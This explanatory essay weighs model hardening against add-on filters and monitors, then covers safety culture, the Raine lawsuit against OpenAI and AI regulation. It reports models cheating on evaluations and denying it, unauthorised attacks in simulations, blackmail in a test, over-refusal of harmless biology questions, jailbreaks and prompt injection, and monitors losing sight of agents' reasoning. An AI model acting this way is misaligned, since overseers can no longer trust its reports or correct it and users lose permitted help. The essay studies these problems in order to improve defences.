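But a deployer also knows things that no model could learn in training. A shop's software can check whether a customer bought the item, and a company that checks identities knows which of its users are virologists. Rules that depend on such facts need information from outside the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the moderate position that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which harms should be handled in the model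 and which in the system.

The bioweapons example holds up less well now than the phishing one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials and working in a laboratory. In late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, that leading models had far surpassed people with PhDs on its biology questions. AISI also found that models had improved considerably at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments fail, which are closer to the hard parts. Hardening a model against such requests might therefore prevent more harm now than it would have in 2024.

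### Quick to change and easy to fit

A company can change an add-on within hours, as xAI did with Grok's system prompt. It can also set different rules for different products. A chatbot for pharmacists has to discuss lethal doses, while one for schoolchildren shouldn't. Both may run on the same rented model, whose weights neither deployer can change.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows how fast a product's behaviour can change after release. SecureBio, which studies biological risks from AI, regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 expert-written biology prompts. Most scores hardly changed between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. A jump like that in a model already on sale is more likely to come from an adjusted filter than from retraining, although the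 test can't show which caused it.

Users may experience this flexibility as inconsistency. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher complains that Claude Opus refused to explain a basic genetics term in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September, Opus 5.5 declined a question about a laboratory method for removing a patient's own cells from a clinical sample. Open-weight models answered it, and an expert colleague scored two of their answers at 85%. This is one question from one annoyed user, but it suggests that legitimate users whom a filter turns away may move to models without one, which the filter's owner wouldn't see.

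### Borrowing refusals from another model

Add-ons are especially useful to a firm that has accidentally weakened its own model. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on medical or financial text can make it more willing to answer dangerous questions, even if the text is harmless. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) try to restore the refusals by borrowing them from a smaller, safety-trained model, which they call the anchor.

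Both models read the question. For each possible next token, the system combines the probability *p* that the anchor gives it with the probability *q* from the specialist model:

α*p* + (1 − α)*q*

The weight α is normally one half. Because the two models may divide text into tokens differently, the system turns the anchor's 50 most likely tokens into text and then into the specialist's tokens. It drops those with no single equivalent, about 12% when the models come from different families. The system mixes only the first six tokens, because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The mathematics model needed 20, because with six it refused and then gave the harmful answer anyway. By default, the system writes three openings, the specialist completes each, and a small judge model picks the safest.

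| Test | Refused without ALIGNBEAM | Refused with it |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench: harmful requests, average of five models | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| HarmBench: harmful requests, average of five models | 25.9% | 76.4% |
| WildJailbreak: disguised harmful requests, average of five models | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard: harmless requests that sound risky, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.0% | 22.3% |
| JBB-Benign: harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 26.0% |

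Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points in a mode that uses a single opening to save compute. The results are impressive for plainly worded requests, but the add-on did almost nothing against disguised ones. On the finance model, refusals of disguised requests fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals that didn't match their list of phrases. But a separate judge model's score also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%, so their explanation is doubtful.

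On the same Llama model, Llama Guard, an ordinary filter, was stronger but less selective. It stopped over 98% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests but also refused about 35% of the harmless OR-Bench ones. A system prompt requesting safe behaviour slightly lowered the refusal rate, which isn't surprising because this version of Llama had never learned to follow instructions. With one opening, ALIGNBEAM roughly doubles the cost of inference, and with three it multiplies it by about five. Like other in-decoding methods, it is of little use to a firm that rents a closed model.

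Chawla and colleagues conclude that safety can be "loaned" to a model at inference time and isn't an intrinsic property of its weights. But the add-on depends on hardening. When they replaced the anchor, the small model that supplies the safety, with a version that had no safety training, refusals of harmful requests fell by about 25 percentage points. Still, one small hardened model can serve many specialist models.

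### What stays with the weights

A hardened model keeps its training wherever it runs, including on a cloud service with no default guardrail or on a forgotten server. A customer can't switch that training off in a settings menu. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a new safety ranking, tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any filter, because a motivated attacker would use them that way.

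Hardening isn't permanent either, since people who have a model's weights can undo its safety training. But most deployers who download a model don't want to do that, so their users keep some protection even if nobody installs a guardrail.

Training can also influence conduct that a content filter wouldn't recognise as harmful. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated when AISI gave them cybersecurity tasks, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. An ordinary content filter would miss this, as it would have missed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

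These findings show why conduct needs hardening, but also that hardening hasn't solved the problem. The developers of these models spend heavily on safety training, and their models still cheated. When agents in one of AISI's own tests took action against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests instead of waiting for better-behaved models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access and the real-time monitoring that it then introduced. Both measures are add-ons, though very different from a content filter.

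Such monitors may also become less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are fading. A monitor typically reads an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so it becomes much less useful if the reasoning stops revealing what the agent is about to do. A developer that relies on monitoring instead of better training may therefore lose that protection over time.

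### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most promising way to harden a model against misuse is to remove dangerous material from its data before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained without text on a dangerous subject remains ignorant of it. The team, which included researchers from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left one model's data unfiltered and removed text related to biological weapons from the data for the others.

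The filter first checked documents against a list of specialist terms. About 92% passed and went straight into the training data. In the strictest version, the team discarded the rest, including much harmless biology. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, or roughly $8,600 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. A developer of a much larger model would pay more, but still little compared with the cost of training.

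O'Brien and colleagues avoided testing real weapons knowledge by asking about related but harmless facts. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers, and they showed no loss on abilities unrelated to biology. They also largely resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Those methods try to suppress knowledge after a model has acquired it, and even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid the ones the team tested.

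Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering can be more precise when it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the related biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which removes one common objection to leaving knowledge out of a model's training data.

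Filtering has serious limits, though. A model can still use a missing fact when someone supplies it, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when the answer was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore regain much of what its developer had removed. None of the defences the team tested, alone or combined, withstood every attack. The team's models were also small and far from the best of their size, so nobody yet knows how well filtering works on a frontier model. Such a model may be able to infer the missing facts from the rest of science.

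Filtering also seems to work much better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be toxic or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning data at Google DeepMind. For example, deleting a set of training prompts didn't remove a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did. Developers may therefore improve behaviour more by supplying good examples than by deleting bad ones.

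Even the durability of filtering is in dispute. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. As intended, the models got worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. But further training could restore the lost ability for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. That figure assumes the attacker already has the data, so it doesn't flatly contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker's main obstacle would be obtaining good data, since the research dataset they used and its tests had cost over $200,000 to make.

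According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify publishing weights. So hardening can also encourage developers to release models. A company that overrates its hardening and publishes the weights can't take them back, whereas it could correct an overrated inference-time filter on a hosted model the next day.

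Some knowledge is also too useful to remove, like the hacking skills that Mythos's customers were paying for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether developers can filter out offensive hacking without damaging defensive security work. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro prevented only a small part of its gain in hacking skill. A developer may therefore prefer a filter even when removing the knowledge would also take few resources.

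### Are safeguards getting stronger?

Official evaluators think the best safeguards are improving but none is secure. Testers have found ways past both filters and safety training, and by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But jailbreaking had become much harder in some areas. The expert effort needed to get help with biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

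That is real progress, but AISI made this comparison on one of the most heavily defended subjects, and it warns that protection varies enormously with the provider, the kind of request and whether the weights are open. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours to break others'. He attributed the improvement mainly to effort and investment, and less to the models' growing abilities. If he is right, safeguards won't get better automatically with each new model, and a company that sees no reward for better safeguards may not build them.

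Later tests support the same conclusion. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

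Most such tests examine the whole system, so they can't show whether training or filters provide the protection. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, SecureBio separated the two by testing several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading biosecurity screening. The model refused every time with all its safeguards on, but an early version with OpenAI's biology filters off rarely refused, although earlier models had refused without filters.

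Customers would never have noticed this weakness, because the filters hid it. SecureBio told OpenAI, and within about two weeks OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. All the versions shared the same underlying checkpoint, so OpenAI may have fixed the weakness without retraining the model. OpenAI's response counts against the idea that a good filter makes a developer indifferent to how the model behaves without it. But OpenAI responded after an outside tester had found the weakness, and few deployers have an outside tester.

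### Which harms need which defence

The choice between hardening and add-ons depends on the harm and on who controls the weights. The table is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and better methods could change several rows.

| Harm | What works | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded requests for hate speech or dangerous instructions, on a hosted model | Safety training or a good filter | Mostly replace each other |
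| Persistent, disguised attempts to get help with a weapon, on a hosted model | Safety training, missing knowledge, filters and account reviews | Add up |
| The same attempts, on downloaded weights | Missing knowledge, and to a lesser extent safety training | Only hardening works |
| Requests that are fine from a security engineer and dangerous from a criminal | Identity checks with different filters for different users | Only add-ons work |
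| Breaches of one company's own rules, such as a refund limit | Ordinary code around the model | Only add-ons work reliably |
| Lying, cheating or sabotage during a long task | Training, with limits on access and monitoring of actions | Add up, but neither is reliable |
| Phishing emails and other harmless-looking text | Email scanners and account reviews | Neither helps much |

A filter and a well-trained model catch mostly the same plainly worded harmful requests, so a deployer that has one gains little from adding the other. This resembles the case in the toy model where the filter and the hardened model miss the same requests, and a strong enough filter leads the deployer to stop hardening the model entirely. Replacing hardening with a filter would do little harm if it happened only for requests like these.

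It does more harm in the second row, where a company may not notice the loss. When the filter blocks a request, a model that would have refused looks the same from outside as one that would have answered, as in SecureBio's test. The difference appears only when someone gets past the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the model would refuse nine in ten of the rest. One request in a thousand then succeeds, compared with one in a hundred if the model refuses nothing. The gain is smaller if disguises that get past the filter also tend to work on the model.

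In some designs, model hardening and filters each make up for a known weakness in the other. A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use dangerous information it finds through a search tool, so it needs a filter on the search results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer hosting its own model could use this ability to its advantage by training the model without the dangerous material, keeping that material in a separate database, and opening the database only to trusted users. A trusted virologist would get full answers, and someone who got past the filters would still be using a model that was never trained on the material.

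## How do add-on defences affect an organisation's safety culture?

A hardened model behind a good filter protects people only while someone maintains both. Engineers have to retest the model after every update, someone has to read the filter's logs, and managers sometimes have to delay a launch. Whether they do this depends on the organisation's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with other aims.

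The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In that report, the group mostly blamed the reactor's operators. In 1991 it defined a safety culture as one that gives nuclear safety the attention it deserves "as an overriding priority". A year later it revised its account of the accident and found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as operators. Under some conditions, the reactor's shutdown rods briefly increased its power. Engineers had noticed this at another plant in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and the reactor's safety depended on operators keeping to certain limits.

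Researchers usually measure safety culture with questionnaires that ask employees, for example, whether managers would stop work over a safety concern or whether colleagues report their own mistakes. The psychologist Dov Zohar published an early version in 1980, based on twenty factories, and found that the scores broadly agreed with safety inspectors' opinions. Assessors may also interview staff, watch them work and read maintenance records.

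Questionnaires can be misleading about how add-ons affect safety culture, because people judge how safe their workplace is partly by how often they see something go wrong. If a filter hides a model's failures from staff, they may rate their company as safer even if they have become less careful. Better evidence comes from records of what people do, such as how long a known flaw stays open or whether anyone tests the model with the filter off.

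### Defences that weaken unnoticed

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents, explains how protection can decay without anyone deciding to weaken it. In his account, workers constantly try small variations in the way they do their jobs. Managers encourage the cheaper variations and workers prefer the easier ones, so normal practice drifts towards the point where an accident can happen.

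Hazardous plants have several defences in case one fails. Rasmussen pointed out that breaching one of them therefore "has no immediate, visible effect", so people may not notice. What one group can safely do also depends on whether other groups have weakened their defences, which it usually can't see. He expected these defences to decay over time wherever pressure to cut costs was strong.

One of his examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. In his analysis, added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had all made the ship less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port with a different kind of berth and put the crew under time pressure. These decisions came from different departments and companies, and nobody involved could see all of them together.

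The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer. Suppose users make 2,000 dangerous requests a month. The filter stops 99% of them and the model refuses 90% of the rest, so two succeed. The model team then trains the model to be more helpful, and it now refuses only half of the dangerous requests it receives. The filter team responds to complaints about false alarms by loosening the filter, which now stops 95%. Either change alone would raise the number of successful requests to ten, but together they raise it to fifty. Each team could have checked its own change, assumed that the other defence was as strong as before, and underestimated the result by a factor of five.

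SecureBio found a weakness of this kind in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, whose refusals were poor. OpenAI fixed them soon after someone examined the model behind the filter.

Rasmussen also warned that a safety improvement can backfire if it makes the loss of control more abrupt. A hardened model with no filter tends to fail gradually, giving a few bad answers that its developer can notice and correct. An unhardened model behind a filter may seem to behave perfectly until someone gets past the filter, and then answer almost anything.

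He had limited faith in campaigns for a better safety culture. He wrote that they can push back against the pressure to save money and effort, but only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise working near it. For an AI company, that would mean regularly testing the model without its filter and giving the results to every team that relies on the model or the filter.

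The main weakness of Rasmussen's theory is that his evidence comes from accidents. Investigators nearly always find neglected defences after a disaster, but they might find just as many at companies that have never had one. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017) describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift he predicted. This shows his explanation is coherent, but we still don't know how often real organisations drift this way, or how far.

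### When a known flaw starts to look normal

Rasmussen's theory is about weaknesses that people don't see, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one that people had known about for years. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals. Engineers had first seen heat damage to a seal in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, and saw it repeatedly after that. Because shuttles kept returning safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

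Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers reported the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and approved each flight through the proper channels. Vaughan didn't find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. The back-up seal made it easier for the engineers to accept the fault in the main one, because they expected the back-up to hold if the main seal failed.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who reports flaws in AI products, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in 2025. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red, he uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. Companies know that a model may follow instructions hidden in an email or a web page, but most of the time nothing bad happens, so they give the model more freedom and check it less. Rehberger argues that they mistake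 the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison shares the concern in a post with the same title and wonders whether anyone will care about these attacks until one causes serious economic harm.

Rehberger's essay is closer to an argument for add-ons than against them. He regards the model as untrusted and wants firm controls around it, such as limits on what an agent can access and approval by a person. The deviance he describes is companies doing without those controls.

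People can also come to accept a guardrail's flaws. A security team that installs a guard model that misses as many attacks as those Faulkner and colleagues tested may know this at first and plan to add something better. After a year without an incident, the plan will probably seem less urgent, even if there were no incidents only because nobody attacked.

A year without incidents is still some evidence of safety, but how much depends on the kind of failure. The space shuttle flew 24 successful missions before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. Those successes were compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12% per flight, so NASA had learned much less from them than it seemed. A million ordinary chatbot exchanges without a serious error are far better evidence, because the same calculation puts the error rate below about three in a million. But this holds only if future exchanges resemble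 past ones and the company would have noticed any errors. Attackers search for unusual inputs that work, so a million ordinary exchanges are very little evidence of safety against attacks.

Rehberger argues by analogy and doesn't measure how companies' attitudes have changed. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, made a similar argument about ordinary software companies, based on anecdotes from his own career. Both accounts are believable, and they suggest that software companies had this habit long before AI add-ons.

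### Removing the hazard

Chemical engineers have long argued for removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. In 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant had held a large amount of hot, flammable liquid under pressure. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, argued that engineers should ask whether a plant needed so much dangerous material, and he titled a 1978 article "What you don't have, can't leak". He recommended using less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, or handling it at lower temperatures and pressures.

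The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, shows how add-on defences depend on an organisation's safety culture. The pesticide plant had several guards against a leak, but its operators had turned off the storage tank's refrigeration, the flare for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber for neutralising the gas couldn't handle so much of it. The gas came from a chemical the plant used only as an intermediate step, so it didn't need to store tonnes of it. Guards need maintenance for as long as a plant runs, so they are only as reliable as the people who run it. Doing without the storage tank would have avoided this dependence.

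The closest equivalent in AI is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Ordinary safety training is more like a guard built into the model, because the model keeps the knowledge and later fine-tuning can weaken its refusals. A company that uses safety training still needs a culture of careful testing, just as it would with a filter.

Kletz's advice is hard to follow, mostly because engineers choose a chemical process early, often before anyone has studied its dangers closely. By the time those dangers are understood, the only affordable change may be another valve or alarm. An AI developer is in the same position if its testers discover a dangerous ability after months of expensive training. Adding a filter takes far less time than retraining the model from scratch on different data.

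Guards are also easier to get credit for, because people are rarely rewarded for ruling out an attack from the start. Some products, such as petrol or a model that defends networks, are useful for the same reason that they are dangerous.

AI developers have one advantage over chemical companies. A chemical plant may run for decades, so a bad early decision lasts a long time. A developer that trains a new model every year can choose safer data each time. But it will only do so if the people who choose the data hear about the failures that the filter caught.

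### Who is responsible for the model's behaviour?

In many companies, those people work in different departments. At the retailer with the support chatbot, the product team might choose the model and write the system prompt, while the security team buys the filter and the lawyers decide which topics it should block. Another company trained the model. Nobody is responsible for finding out how the model behaves without these protections.

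This arrangement can last a long time because each team has a reasonable answer to any question about safety. The product team can point to the filter, the security team can show that it works as the vendor promised, and the lawyers have a written policy. The simplest remedy is to make one person responsible for how the whole product behaves and give that person a budget for testing the model without the filter. An organisation can still do this after installing an add-on, but the add-on makes it easier to put off.

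A safety system may also detect a problem that nobody acts on. Matthew and Maria Raine allege that this happened before the death of their son, Adam, in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI. They allege that the company's moderation system scored every message and image he sent to ChatGPT and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025, the month he died. According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him, although they routinely blocked requests for copyrighted material.

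If these figures are right, detection was part of the problem. The Raines also allege that the last photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, though it should have caused alarm given everything before it. A rule that reacted only to single messages scoring above 90% would have acted 23 times in several months and missed that photograph. The steep rise in flags was a much clearer warning, but someone, or some other part of the system, would have had to look at the account as a whole to act on it.

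It is also uncertain who saw the scores and when. In a 2024 description of its moderation methods, OpenAI said it used a specially trained version of its moderation tool in several places, including shared conversations and custom versions of ChatGPT. This doesn't establish whether the tool was scoring private messages as Adam wrote them. If it was, OpenAI had warnings and didn't act on them, but if the scores came from a later analysis, they show only what the company could have detected.

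The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately put engagement ahead of safety, not that the failure came from a confused division of work. They say that days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, the company dropped its rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm and instructed it to keep the conversation going instead. They also say it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. A flat refusal isn't necessarily the safest response to someone in distress, so dropping that rule doesn't by itself prove a bad motive. But if the allegations are true, OpenAI loosened the model's own limits while its monitoring led to no intervention.

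The complaint also questions how OpenAI tested the model. GPT-4o reportedly scored 100% on a single-prompt test of requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on a later test with longer conversations. The later test may also have used harder examples, so conversation length might not explain the whole difference. Still, staff who saw only the first score would have had good reason to believe the problem was solved.

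OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer filed on 25 November 2025, said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes another part of the defence, in which OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and notes that the terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. In a public statement, OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's figures against them.

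The case is still at an early stage. A 3 February order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined it with eleven other lawsuits and paused them all until a new judge was appointed. OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That decision didn't address whether the allegations are true.

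Add-on defences aren't the only thing that can damage a safety culture. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the risks of very powerful AI, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was complaining about competing priorities and a shortage of computing power for safety research, not about filters. A company without any filters could have had the same problem.

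### What people can learn from a guardrail

A guardrail can also strengthen a safety culture. Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and a guardrail is also a way of measuring. If the retailer's filter blocks forty replies a week about mixing cleaning products, the product team learns that customers often ask about this and that the model often answers badly. Without the filter, the team might not find this out until a customer is injured.

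Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, so that others can learn from a mistake before it kills anyone. A filter produces similar reports of near misses automatically, whereas a hardened model that declines a request may leave no record unless someone sets up a separate system to log refusals.

Running a guardrail also gives some employees a reason to think about safety every day. At Bell Labs, the people who ran AT&T's gateway also kept checking the machines behind it. A bank whose chatbot has no guardrail may not employ anyone whose job includes thinking about the chatbot's safety.

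OpenAI's response to the deaths and lawsuits is partly consistent with this view. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which notify parents of some safety concerns. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes plans to let adults name a trusted person who would receive similar notifications. Both features alert someone outside the company who can act. OpenAI also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and continued training to help its models recognise distress. The company was therefore improving its add-ons and its models at the same time, but it was under heavy legal and public pressure, so we can't isolate the effect of the monitoring alone.

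The *Challenger* disaster shows that keeping records doesn't guarantee safety. NASA's engineers had plenty of records and discussed the damaged seals in many meetings. The paperwork may even have helped make the damage seem normal, because each signed approval became a precedent for the next. A filter's log also leaves out whatever the filter missed. A team could see blocked attacks increase every month and feel increasingly safe while missed attacks increased just as fast.

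A dedicated safety team can have a similar drawback if other employees conclude that safety is no longer their concern. Rasmussen thought that when regulators set goals instead of detailed rules, safety should become part of ordinary management decisions, which would make a separate safety department obsolete. An AI company may still need one, because someone has to understand attacks that most product managers have never heard of. But guardrail staff will probably do more good if they attend the meetings where the company chooses its models and launch dates, and if they can delay a launch.

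Surveys of companies that use AI offer only indirect evidence of how add-on defences affect safety culture. Netskope's survey suggests that many companies use their logs to reconstruct what an agent did, which at least lets them learn from it. Markup AI's suggests that human checks continue despite confidence in automatic ones. But both surveys describe controls and opinions at one point in time, so they can't show whether installing a guardrail made anyone more or less careful.

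A large company could test this directly by introducing a guardrail in some departments a few months before others. It could then compare how often the two groups tested their models without the guardrail, how quickly they dealt with reported flaws, and whether their employees could name the person responsible for the model's behaviour. It would also have to plant a few known faults behind the guardrail, under controlled conditions, and see which teams found them. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell a department that had stopped looking for problems from one that had none.

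## Do law, contracts and insurance reward hardening or add-ons?

Law, contracts and insurance can all put pressure on a company's safety habits. Whether that pressure leads anyone to harden a model depends on who faces it and what it requires. A law that only requires a retailer to have a filter gives nobody a reason to train a better model. A developer does have a reason if it must pay for every injury its model causes, even if the law never mentions training.

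### The European rules for developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

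Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning very large harms such as help with a biological weapon. It lets them choose the method. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

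The code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives eight examples of safety measures, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, and fine-tuning the model to refuse. Developers may choose their measures, but these must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and suit the way they release the model. A very good filter might therefore be enough for a hosted model like Claude Fable, but not for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public.

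Other parts of the code make it less attractive to rely on a filter alone. Developers must sort models into risk tiers based mainly on their capabilities, so adding a filter doesn't move a model to a lower tier. Training the model to refuse probably doesn't either, because the ability is still there, but leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data can. Developers must also allow a safety margin for defences "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". They must report how the risk with all defences in place compares with the risk from the model "fully elicited", or pushed to show everything it can do. A developer with a poorly hardened model behind a strong filter would have to disclose that difference to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

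CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice that may shape what other countries expect. But a company that meets this minimum can't be sure it has complied with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, regulators presume that a company complies only if it follows harmonised standards, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. This uncertainty gives developers some reason to do more than the minimum.

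The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closer to favoring hardening. Article 9 requires providers to remove or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", and to use control measures for risks they can't eliminate. Kletz gave chemical engineers much the same advice. But Article 9 covers the design of the whole system, including any filter, so a software firm that rents a model and builds a filter around it can argue that it has reduced the risk by design.

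The EU also postponed these rules in amendments that received final approval in June 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The retailer's support chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act, so the main duty is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

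### California's plans and protocols

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must explain how it assesses dangerous abilities and applies mitigations, but the law doesn't set a level of safety or specify mitigations, so a developer can rely on a filter if that is what its framework describes. Each violation, including breaking a promise in the framework, can bring a fine of up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise little.

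In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its evaluation system and decide how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail matters because if developers only have to state in a framework that they use "safeguards", outsiders can't tell whether the model would be safe without them.

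SB 243 took effect at the same time and covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. It binds the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, even if another company trained the model. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

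A guard model that detects such messages and displays a hotline number would meet most of this requirement, but it might not do much to protect the user. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence is that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The law does let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and operators that comply with it still have their other legal duties. Customer-service bots like the retailer's are exempt.

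### China's pass marks

China has the most exact rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public, and an official technical document from February 2024 translated them into numerical requirements. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

The 2024 document requires a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The limit on wrong refusals is unusual, and it keeps companies from passing by blocking everything. If the keyword list wrongly blocks 4% of the questions the service should answer, the model can refuse only about 1% of the rest.

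Assuming that testers count a block by the filter as a refusal, a company can pass the refusal test with a better filter and spend less on hardening. If the model itself refuses 80% of the forbidden questions, an add-on has to catch three-quarters of the rest to reach the 95% pass mark, and if the model refuses only half, the add-on has to catch nine-tenths of the rest.

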